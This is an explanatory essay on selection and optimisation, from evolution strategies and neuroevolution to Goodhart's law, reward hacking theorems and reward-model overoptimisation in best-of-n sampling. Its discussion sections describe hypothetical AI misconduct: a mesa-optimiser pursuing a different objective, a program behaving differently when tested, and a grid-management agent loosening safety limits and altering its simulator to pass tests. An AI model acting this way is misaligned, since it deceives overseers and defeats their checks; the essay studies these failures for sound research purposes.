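Take a network with error U(x), and train it with the (1+1) evolution strategy, keeping the step size σ fixed. Over a short enough distance, the error is a straight slope, and half of all mutations go downhill. The search keeps those and rejects the rest. Sideways movements cancel on average, but the downhill ones do not, which leaves an average step of

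$$-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{\nabla U}{|\nabla U|}$$

The average step points exactly down the gradient. In the two-parameter example at (4, 3), with σ = 0.1, it is (−0.032, −0.024), straight towards the target. Its length doesn't depend on how steep the slope is, because the rule rejects every uphill move, large or small.

Under the acceptance rule from simulated annealing, at a fixed temperature T, steeper slopes lead to more rejections, and the average step becomes −(σ²/2T)∇U. The process is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of σ²/2T, plus random noise.

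The proof makes several assumptions:

- A network's error depends only on its parameters, so the same network always gets the same score. Random batches of data and games with chance events break this assumption.
- The error is nearly a straight slope over the length of a mutation. Under the annealing rule, the change in error must also be small compared with T.
- Mutations are independent normal draws. If they differ in size between parameters, the result still holds in a rescaled form.
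- The equivalence concerns the average over many runs that start from the same network.

The proof does not depend on the network's architecture. Whitelam and colleagues tested it on networks that learned a sine wave. With 90 parameters, the average of 1,000 hill-climbing runs closely followed the path of gradient descent. With eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, each weight, averaged over 100 runs, was almost the same as under gradient descent. Larger mutations weakened the match.

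The two acceptance rules differ in how closely a single run resembles the average. Under strict hill climbing, smaller mutations bring each run closer to the gradient path, because the noise shrinks relative to the distance travelled. At a fixed temperature the noise doesn't shrink in this way, and single runs in one test barely resembled gradient descent. Such a run also keeps moving among low-error networks and never settles at a minimum.

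The equivalence is often of limited practical use because it is most accurate when hill climbing is inefficient. On Rechenberg's round landscape, 27% of trials at the best step size are improvements. The straight-slope assumption holds only when the success rate is close to 50%, which requires much shorter steps and slows progress. The proof also does not cover searches that make large jumps or recombine candidates.

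### A genetic algorithm without gradient estimates

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, tested whether a search could train a large network without estimating a gradient at all. They evolved networks with more than four million parameters to play 13 Atari games, using a very simple genetic algorithm:

1. Score a population of 1,000 networks.
2. Make the highest-scoring networks the parents.
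3. Pick a parent at random, copy it, and add normal noise to all its parameters. Repeat until the next generation is one short of full.
4. Add an unchanged copy of the best network.

The algorithm did not use crossover. To reduce the influence of lucky scores, it tested the top ten networks on 30 more episodes each before choosing the best.

The genetic algorithm did about as well overall as the established methods. It beat the evolution strategy, A3C and DQN, a method that learns to predict the future reward of each action, on 6 of the 13 games each. The games varied greatly, as these scores show:

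| Game | DQN | A3C | Evolution strategy | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 1,099 | 3,790 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Atlantis | 279,987 | 911,091 | 1,267,410 | 26,371 | 76,273 |

The most surprising results came from random search, which only generates networks and keeps the best. It beat DQN on three games, the evolution strategy on three and A3C on six. Such and colleagues included it to check whether selection helped, and the genetic algorithm beat it on every game, significantly on nine.

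In Frostbite, the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo and then enters it. In less than an hour, a search found a random network that did this and scored 3,620. Its median score over 200 new starting conditions was 3,170, so it had not just memorised a lucky sequence of moves.

These results show that good networks for some games are common enough to find by guessing, and that the gradient methods of the time failed to find them. They are weaker evidence that selection rivals gradient descent in general. Such and colleagues chose some games because the evolution strategy had done well or badly on them, and they called their comparisons preliminary because they had too few runs. They used the original DQN, without later improvements, and trained it on a fifth as many frames because it was so much slower. The A3C scores came from different starting conditions.

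On the humanoid walking task, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times longer than the evolution strategy and still did slightly worse. Such and colleagues could not explain this. They also built a version of Lehman and Stanley's hard maze in which the network's input was an image of the whole maze. The genetic algorithm, the evolution strategy, DQN and a variant of A3C all failed to reach the goal when optimising for reward. Novelty search solved the maze, again with a network of more than four million parameters.

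### Networks found by guessing

A network must also generalise, meaning it must work on data it was not trained on. Large networks have enough parameters to memorise their training data, so it is not obvious why they generalise. A common explanation is that gradient descent tends to find solutions that generalise rather than ones that only memorise.

In 2023, *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, tested this explanation by removing gradient descent. Their guess-and-check method draws all of a network's parameters at random, and redraws them all until the network classifies every training example correctly. If generalisation required gradient descent, these networks should do badly on new examples. In tests with few training examples, their accuracy on new examples was comparable to that of networks trained by gradient descent.

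The proposed explanation, called the volume hypothesis, is that among all the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise take up far more volume than those that don't. A random draw that fits the data would then be likely to generalise.

Guess-and-check is feasible only with very few examples. If a random network labelled examples from two classes as if by coin flips, one network in 65,536 would get 16 examples right, and about one in a billion billion would get 60 right. To use more data, Chiang and colleagues also tried pattern search, which changes parameters by fixed steps and keeps changes that lower the error. The slides for a conference talk, *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, include tests of pattern search on up to 1,000 images from ten classes. These tests are weaker evidence against the importance of gradient descent than guess-and-check is, because pattern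 search is a form of hill climbing and may approximately follow the gradient.

According to slides by Chiang and colleagues, gradient descent did much better than guessing unless they compared networks with similar training error. A guessed network usually only just classifies the training examples correctly, while gradient descent keeps making the correct answers more certain. Matching networks by error is a reasonable way to test whether gradient descent has some further effect on generalisation, but it removes the effect of reaching low error easily, which is one of gradient descent's practical advantages.

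The experiments therefore show that gradient descent is not necessary for generalisation in these small tasks. It may still influence which solution a large network reaches, and the experiments don't show that guessing could replace it. According to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), it was still an open question whether the volume hypothesis holds for wide and deep networks.

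### Biological evolution as a guide to trained models

If selection and gradient descent can lead to similar results, we might learn something about trained networks from natural selection. Evan Hubinger and colleagues used this comparison in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They distinguish a base optimiser, which is the training procedure, from a mesa-optimiser, which is a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. That objective may differ from the one the training procedure used to select the network.

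Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but it produced people who do not generally try to leave as many copies of their genes as possible. They want food, sex, status and the company of their children, which used to go together with reproduction. Contraception lets people satisfy some of these desires without reproducing.

Some writers extend the comparison to predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly grow much faster than its training can control. They argue that evolution built human brains slowly, and that humans then built a civilisation in a tiny fraction of that time. Gradient descent might likewise produce a system that improves much faster than gradient descent could improve it.

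Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects this argument. Natural selection acted on genomes, which only set up a brain's later learning. Each animal learned throughout its life, but nearly everything it learned was lost when it died, and selection then slightly changed the mix of genes in the next generation. Human culture allowed learned knowledge to accumulate, which made rapid progress possible. Gradient descent edits the network directly and keeps what the network has learned from one update to the next, so it has no such loss to overcome.

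How much these differences matter depends on the inference. One clear example is enough to support the limited inference that strong selection for one objective can produce a system that pursues another, and humans are such an example. For this inference, it matters little that selection changed genomes while gradient descent changes weights, because neither process can separate two objectives that lead to the same behaviour in every case it scores. The randomness of mutations also matters little, since random mutation with selection can follow a gradient too.

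The differences between natural selection and gradient descent weaken the stronger inference that trained networks will probably end up with the wrong objective. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so selection could influence people's goals only through inherited drives and ways of learning. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to turn into a goal. A language model trained on human writing may already represent what its designers want, and gradient descent can change the connections that use this representation. Training therefore has a possible route to the intended objective that evolution lacked, but it may still produce a different one.

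Learning within one lifetime may be a closer comparison, with the brain's reward signals acting as the training score, but it gives mixed support for optimism. People often come to value the things that rewarded them, such as friends or music, rather than the reward signal itself, but they sometimes become addicted to drugs that trigger the signal directly.

The difference that matters for the sharp left turn is how much learning carries over from one update to the next. A human generation lasts about 800 million seconds, during which a brain learns almost continuously while selection acts roughly once. If earlier animals were held back because that learning was lost, the speed of human progress is weak evidence that AI will make a similar jump. Critics of Pope reply that he misdescribes evolutionary history, and some animals do pass on learned behaviour, such as birdsong and tool use. Others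 object that explaining one rapid change does not justify ignoring evolution as evidence altogether.

Pope's explanation removes one reason to expect a sudden jump but doesn't rule one out. A trained system could still accumulate its own discoveries faster than further training could shape how it used them. Whether that happens depends on the system, not on why human culture developed so quickly.

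## Why selecting on an imperfect score fails: the theory since 1975

Gradient descent and mutation with selection both improve the score whether or not it matches the intended objective. Economists and social scientists described this problem long before machine-learning researchers did.

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). For example, a steady link between the money supply and spending may last only until a central bank tries to control spending through it. In 1976 the psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about public statistics, arguing that people are more tempted to distort an indicator the more it matters in decisions. His examples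 included school test scores.

In both cases, people change their behaviour in response to the measure. James Smith and Robert Winkler showed in 2006 that choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose three projects are all worth exactly 0, and an analyst's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Anyone who picks the project with the highest estimate should therefore expect to get 0.85 less than the estimate. Smith and Winkler called this the optimizer's curse.

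### Four ways a proxy can fail

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms:

| Type | Why the proxy fails | Example from search |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score contains error, and selection favours lucky errors as well as good candidates | A chemical plant keeps a worse setting after one lucky run |
| Extremal | The proxy follows the intended value for ordinary candidates but not for extreme ones | Sims's twitching swimmers exploited simulator errors that were large only for fast movements |
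| Causal | The proxy and the intended value usually occur together, but raising the proxy does not raise the value | Selection for long answers produces answers that are longer but no better |
| Adversarial | An agent with goals of its own manipulates the proxy | A program recognises that it is in a test and behaves differently there |

*Embedded Agency* illustrates regressional failure with a basketball team that chooses its players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better players, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. Extremal failures are more drastic. If the team could choose the tallest man on record, it would get Robert Wadlow, who was 2.72 metres tall and needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate, because they can appear suddenly as the search becomes stronger.

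*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers. Reward models are networks trained to predict how people would rate a text. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Selecting on its scores then gives longer answers without more information. According to the paper, the language models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a score deliberately, so no adversarial effects were expected, but the results might not hold for stronger models. Ofria's digital organisms, which stopped copying themselves when they received the test inputs, had an effect similar to deliberate manipulation without having any goals.

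### The best of 1,000

A simple model of the regressional type has an exact solution. Each candidate has an intended value V. The evaluator adds an error X, so the proxy score is U = V + X. V and X are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The search draws 1,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest U.

The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.24 on average. U has a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.58. Since V and X have the same distribution, each accounts for half of any given score on average:

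$$E[V \mid U] = \frac{U}{2}$$

The winner's expected value is therefore 2.29, and the other 2.29 of its expected score is error, so someone who took the score literally would be disappointed. The winner is still much better than the average candidate, whose value is 0, and its value is below average in only one search out of 1,001. Selecting on V directly would give an expected value of 3.24.

| Candidates | Winner's average score U | Winner's average value V |
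|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 |

In this model, more searching always helps, though the gains get smaller. Raising the winner's value from 2.29 to 4.58 would take more than ten billion candidates.

Selection gains less value when the evaluator is less accurate. If the error has a standard deviation of s, V accounts on average for a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of the score. With s = 3, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an average score of about 10.3 but an average value of about 1.0.

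*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest type to beat, because Bayes' theorem gives the correction, which is to multiply each score by that fraction. Smith and Winkler recommended the same kind of adjustment. If all the scores are equally noisy, it removes the disappointment but doesn't change the winner. If some are noisier than others, it can change the winner too. Suppose one candidate scores 4 on a test with an error variance of 3, and another scores 3 on a test with an error variance of 1. Their expected values are 4/4 = 1 and 3/2 = 1.5, so the candidate with the lower score is the better choice.

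### Heavy-tailed errors

The normal model is encouraging because very large normal errors are extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also treats the score as value plus error, and finds only a weak Goodhart effect when the error is normal. But if the error follows a power law and has a thicker tail than the value, higher scores go with lower values among the top scorers.

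Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what happens in the limit. They considered the candidates whose score U is at least some threshold t, and let t grow without bound. The average V of these candidates falls back to the average V of all candidates under three conditions:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger requirement than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is huge, it is almost always because one of them is huge.
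- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. Precisely, for some p > 1, t to the power p times P(V > t)/P(X > t) approaches zero.

Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the selected candidates are no worse than random ones. The search has simply achieved nothing.

This happens because a good candidate no longer has much of an advantage. If selection requires a score of 10, a good candidate with V = 2 needs an error of at least 8, while an average one with V = 0 needs at least 10. If errors are normal, the good candidate is about 80 million times more likely to be selected. If the probability of an error above x falls as 1/x³, the good candidate is only about twice as likely to be selected ((10/8)³ ≈ 1.95), and at a threshold of 100 its advantage shrinks to 6%. When V is standard normal, the selected candidates have an average V of about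 0.3 at a threshold of 10 and 0.03 at a threshold of 100.

Kwa and colleagues also proved a result in the opposite direction. The average V of the selected candidates grows without limit if X and V are independent, V has a finite mean but no upper limit, and the tail of X falls faster than any exponential. Neither theorem covers an exactly exponential tail. If the probability of an error larger than $x$ is proportional to $e^{-x}$ for large $x$, and V is standard normal, the average V of the selected candidates levels off at 1.

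They tested this with a simulation of best-of-n sampling. V had a standard deviation of 2 and came from either a normal distribution or a t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which has somewhat heavier tails. The error usually had a standard deviation of 1, so most of the variation in scores came from real differences in value. They varied n from 1 to 65,536 and ran 100 trials in each case:

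| Distribution of the error | Average V of the winner as n increased |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rose throughout |
| Lognormal, or t with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom | In five of six cases, rose and then began to fall at an n of about 100 to 1,000 |
| Lévy, which is so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite | Never rose significantly above zero |

In the sixth case, the errors had 5 degrees of freedom and the values had 10. Kwa and colleagues place the peak at around n = 100,000, which is beyond the largest n they say they tested, so the peak's position is uncertain.

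The rise occurs because values vary more than errors among ordinary candidates, so a high score mostly reflects a high value. As n grows, the sample becomes more likely to contain an error larger than any realistic value, which causes the fall.

### Why limiting the shift may not help

Engineers who train language models on a reward model usually penalise the KL divergence between the new model and the original. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, often in units called nats. The engineers hope that a model which stays close to the original will produce texts that the reward model can score accurately.

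Kwa and colleagues proved that such a penalty cannot guarantee this when the scores are heavy-tailed. A model can raise its average score by any amount with almost no KL divergence, by very rarely producing an output with an enormous score. Suppose the probability of a score above x is 1/x³. If one output in 100,000 now scores above a million, the average score rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. With standard normal scores, the same rise would require at least 112 nats. If the enormous scores are all due to error, the average value barely changes.

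The theorem guarantees that such models exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues showed that it can in an artificial case, by training a small language model on a reward with an added heavy-tailed error based on how often "the" appeared. Partway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later, its texts consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. They noted that limiting the size of the rewards would have prevented this.

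Real reward models seem less dangerous in this respect. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings with two open reward models, and 16,000 strings generated by a language model with one of them. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, though one of the tests on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with exceptionally high scores, but found none high enough to make the strategy work. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a small part of the possible strings, so this is good but incomplete evidence that the tails are light.

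### When the error depends on the value

Experiments on reward models have nevertheless found that true quality eventually falls as selection gets stronger. If the error distribution really has light tails, independent errors should not cause this. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true quality, for instance because texts that the reward model greatly overrates have features that people dislike.

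Suppose half of all candidates are sound, with a value of 1, and half are exploits, with a value of −1. Each group's scores are normal and centred on its true value, but the exploits' scores are less predictable, with a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. Raising the minimum score first improves the selection and then ruins it:

| Minimum score | Sound candidates among those selected | Average value |
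|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 |
| 0 | 69% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 3% | −0.95 |

The errors in this example are normal and average zero in each group, so neither light tails nor an unbiased evaluator is enough to prevent harm. Strong selection here gives candidates much worse than randomly chosen ones, which does not happen in the heavy-tailed case with independent errors.

In a related example from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal, and the evaluator scores a candidate without error if V is below −1 or above 1. Between those limits it adds a normal error with a variance of 4. Almost every candidate with a very high score is then a mediocre one with a large positive error, because a V of 10 is much rarer than an error of 9. As the threshold rises, the average V of the selected candidates appears to approach 1, not 0 as they state, because a candidate with V close to 1 needs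 a slightly smaller error to reach the threshold than other mediocre candidates do. Their main point still holds, since the average V stops improving even though the errors are light-tailed and unbiased.

### Attributes missing from the proxy

A score can also fail without any random error if it leaves out something that matters. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a world with several attributes that compete for limited resources. A person cares about every attribute but gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of them.

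Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), so the true utility is A + B + C + D. The resource limit is A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. C and D are hard to measure, so the proxy is A + B. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0, and the site starts with A and B at 1 and C and D at 7. Optimising the proxy could then take it through these states:

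| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the trade is worthwhile, because revenue and engagement start low and a small reduction in the other attributes raises them a lot. By the end, the site loses its last bit of diversity and well-being for an increase of about 0.1 in the proxy.

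Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this is general in their model. If the optimisation settles at some state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. Their main theorem says when this makes the person arbitrarily worse off. It assumes the following:

- Utility and resource use are continuous and increase with every attribute, so lowering one attribute always frees resources for others.
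- The proxy is continuous, increases with each attribute it mentions, and leaves out at least one that the person cares about.
- The robot optimises fully, meaning that it brings the proxy to its highest possible level, or raises it without limit if there is none.
- For every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that utility is compact, which here means that it is bounded in every direction. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

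Then, however low a level of utility we choose, full optimisation ends at or below it, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The compactness condition is also necessary for this guarantee. Under some technical assumptions, compactness holds if each attribute contributes less and less utility for the resources it uses.

The theorem applies to any optimisation method, including evolution and gradient descent. Its least realistic assumption is probably that an omitted attribute can fall very far. In the website example, diversity and well-being cannot fall below 0, which keeps utility at 14.1 or above and prevents the loss from being disastrous.

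### Unhackable proxies

Given these dangers, a designer might look for a proxy that is safe however the search behaves. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when such proxies exist. Their candidates are policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

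$$J_{true}(\pi) < J_{true}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{proxy}(\pi) > J_{proxy}(\pi')$$

where J is the expected total reward. In other words, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy and makes the true result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between, because it then never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one.

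This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy scores them 0.5 and 0.4, but their true values are 0.5 and 1.4.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Their first theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning it includes some policy and all sufficiently small changes to its probabilities. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions slope in different directions, moving in some direction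 raises one and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because those sets also contain open sets.

A second theorem is somewhat hopeful. It shows that for any finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, and any true reward, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without being constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this theorem needs the extra condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on one line. Three policies that clean only the attic, with probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, break this condition. Any reward ranks them in one order, in the reverse order, or all equal, so no proxy can rank two of them equal and the third differently.

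The same work extends the first theorem to evaluators that reward the right things but simulate the world wrongly, as Sims's did. On large sets of policies, such a simulation almost always ranks at least two in the wrong order. On finite sets, the conditions of the second theorem guarantee a safe, imperfect reward but not a safe, imperfect simulation.

These theorems are easy to over-interpret, since a single misranked pair makes a proxy hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this definition of hackability is "clearly too restrictive". In the normal model above, the score puts a quarter of all pairs of candidates in the wrong order, yet the top-scoring of 1,000 candidates is still 2.29 standard deviations better than average. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition counts policies a search would almost never find, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate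 change and neglects the dishes, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking in practice. Their results rule out an absolute guarantee against hacking for most proxies, but don't show how much harm to expect.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to show that the harm would be severe if the system were sufficiently capable. In their model, an agent knows how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both the proxy and the true reward depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

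They compare two agents that know nothing about what the designer wants. One chooses its actions without any knowledge of the environment, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The other pursues an arbitrary goal with great skill, and may rearrange the world in ways that are terrible for people. In the model, a result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels, so the catastrophic results come from competent agents.

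The main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. In a simplified version, each outcome is safe with probability q and attainable with probability a, and the designer wants a safe result with probability s, which is greater than q. The proxy then needs at least this many bits:

$$\frac{1}{a}\left[s\log_2\frac{s}{q} + (1-s)\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-q}\right]$$

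The expression in brackets is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/a appears because the designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to identify enough alternatives. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, one in a million is attainable and s is 0.9, the proxy needs at least 8.5 million bits, or about a megabyte.

Marklund and colleagues expect the figures for real tasks to be much larger. For an agent that maintains software, an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes, and that a proxy might need millions or billions of them. Their example is an agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for avoiding outages and passing simulated tests. It could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the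 simulator so that it still passed the tests. A designer could forbid any one of these tricks, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many to list.

The weakest assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learned one blackout was bad would then learn nothing about any other blackout, whereas real preferences follow patterns. Marklund and colleagues recognise this and prove a second version, in which outcomes form known groups and every outcome in a group is equally good. The relevant probability is then the chance that the agent can reach a group. They argue that this may be as small as the probability for single outcomes, but they assume that similar outcomes are attainable in exactly the same circumstances. If the agent could always reach one of the groups, perhaps by leaving things as they were, the factor 1/a would be 1 and the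 bound in the example would fall to 8.5 bits. So the theorem shows how a safe proxy could require an impossible amount of information, but it doesn't show that real proxies do.

### The case for moderate optimisation

Most of these results describe a search taken to its limit. Critics of the pessimistic reading can reply that a search can stop before that point, and the same papers contain results that support this reply.

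Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a proxy can be reliable close to the starting point under two conditions. The first is that the proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources, and treats the others as fixed at their current values. The second is that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to improve one in the proxy. Within some distance of the start, any change by the robot that raises the proxy then also raises true utility. In the website example, revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity seven times that of diversity and well-being, so A + B is a good proxy at first. The four sensitivities become equal when every attribute reaches 5, which is where utility peaks.

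The designer can therefore keep making progress by checking regularly and changing the proxy, as long as the robot doesn't change the world too much between checks. If the robot can also keep all the omitted attributes exactly constant, repeated updates lead to the best possible state. This is hard to do, since the designer left those attributes out because they were hard to measure or list. Without the efficiency condition, the only policy that guarantees no loss is to switch the robot off immediately.

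Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They start from the policies that look best without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward, and limit how far the agent moves from them. As long as some of these policies may turn out to be better than others, some combination of proxy and selection pressure improves on the starting point. This holds even if the proxy contains very little information about the true reward. But they prove only that such a combination exists. They don't show how large the improvement is or how a designer could find the right pressure.

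The peak is hard to find in practice. In the simulation by Kwa and colleagues, the best n ranged from about 100 to tens of thousands or more, depending on the tails of the error. The proxy score keeps rising on both sides of the peak, so a designer who sees only that score can't tell when to stop. Finding the peak requires another measurement of V, such as a held-out evaluation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a rule for one case. They assumed that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and that the designer learns about them only by asking people to compare M pairs of answers. If K is the permitted KL divergence in nats, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question, the average gain in true reward is at most

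$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Taking the best of 1,000 shifts the distribution by about 5.9 nats, which limits the gain to 3.44σ. This limit is close to the 3.24σ gain from selecting on V directly in the normal model. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the data limit the gain to about 4.2σ, however strong the selection. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow only as fast as the logarithm of pM. A smaller budget forgoes some of the possible gain, while a larger one adds selection pressure that the data cannot support.

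## Picking the best of many language-model answers, from 2020 to 2026

Best-of-n sampling gave researchers a simple way to test this theory on language models, because one number, n, sets the selection pressure. The model draws all n answers independently, whereas an evolutionary algorithm builds later answers on earlier winners.

The evaluator is usually a test or a reward model. A reward model is a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that its scores predict those choices. If two answers score $r_1$ and $r_2$, the usual formula for the chance that people prefer the first is $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used a reward model to improve summaries in 2020, and others soon did the same for question answering and general assistance.

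### How far selection shifts the answers

The KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary answers has a short formula. Let u be the fraction of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer. In a single draw, u is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. For an answer to win among n, the other n − 1 must all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers:

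$$KL = \log n + (n-1)\,E[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n for the best of n answers. When n is 1,000, this gives 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats.

| n | KL divergence in nats | Square root of the KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

The derivation assumes that no two answers have the same score. If a question has only two possible answers, each equally likely, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the formula as an upper bound.

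### The gold-model experiment

To measure overoptimisation, an experimenter needs to know the true quality of the answers at every level of selection, which would take a very large number of human judgements. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this cost by letting a large reward model stand in for people. The experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had four steps:

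1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters defined the true quality of every answer.
2. A language model wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model marked the better one in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of these comparisons. The other 10,000 served to check them.
4. Gao and colleagues optimised the language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

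With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and count the gold score from the level of the unoptimised model. These curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it, with separate values for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

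Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, with the gain measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The gain then peaks at 1.25, at 6.25 nats or about 1,400 answers. At 60,000 answers it is still 1.16, and it would take about 200 billion to lose all of it. If the formula still holds that far out, it is therefore hard to lose the whole gain by sampling too many answers. If a better proxy halves β, the peak gain doubles to 2.5, but reaching it takes about 200 billion answers.

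Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher level. Its gold score still peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

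Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal failure, because strong selection favours answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Heavy-tailed errors could also produce a fall, so the shape of the curve is not enough to identify the cause.

### Why KL divergence can't compare the two methods

At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning gained less than best-of-n and overoptimised less. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, so this result does not show that reinforcement learning is safer.

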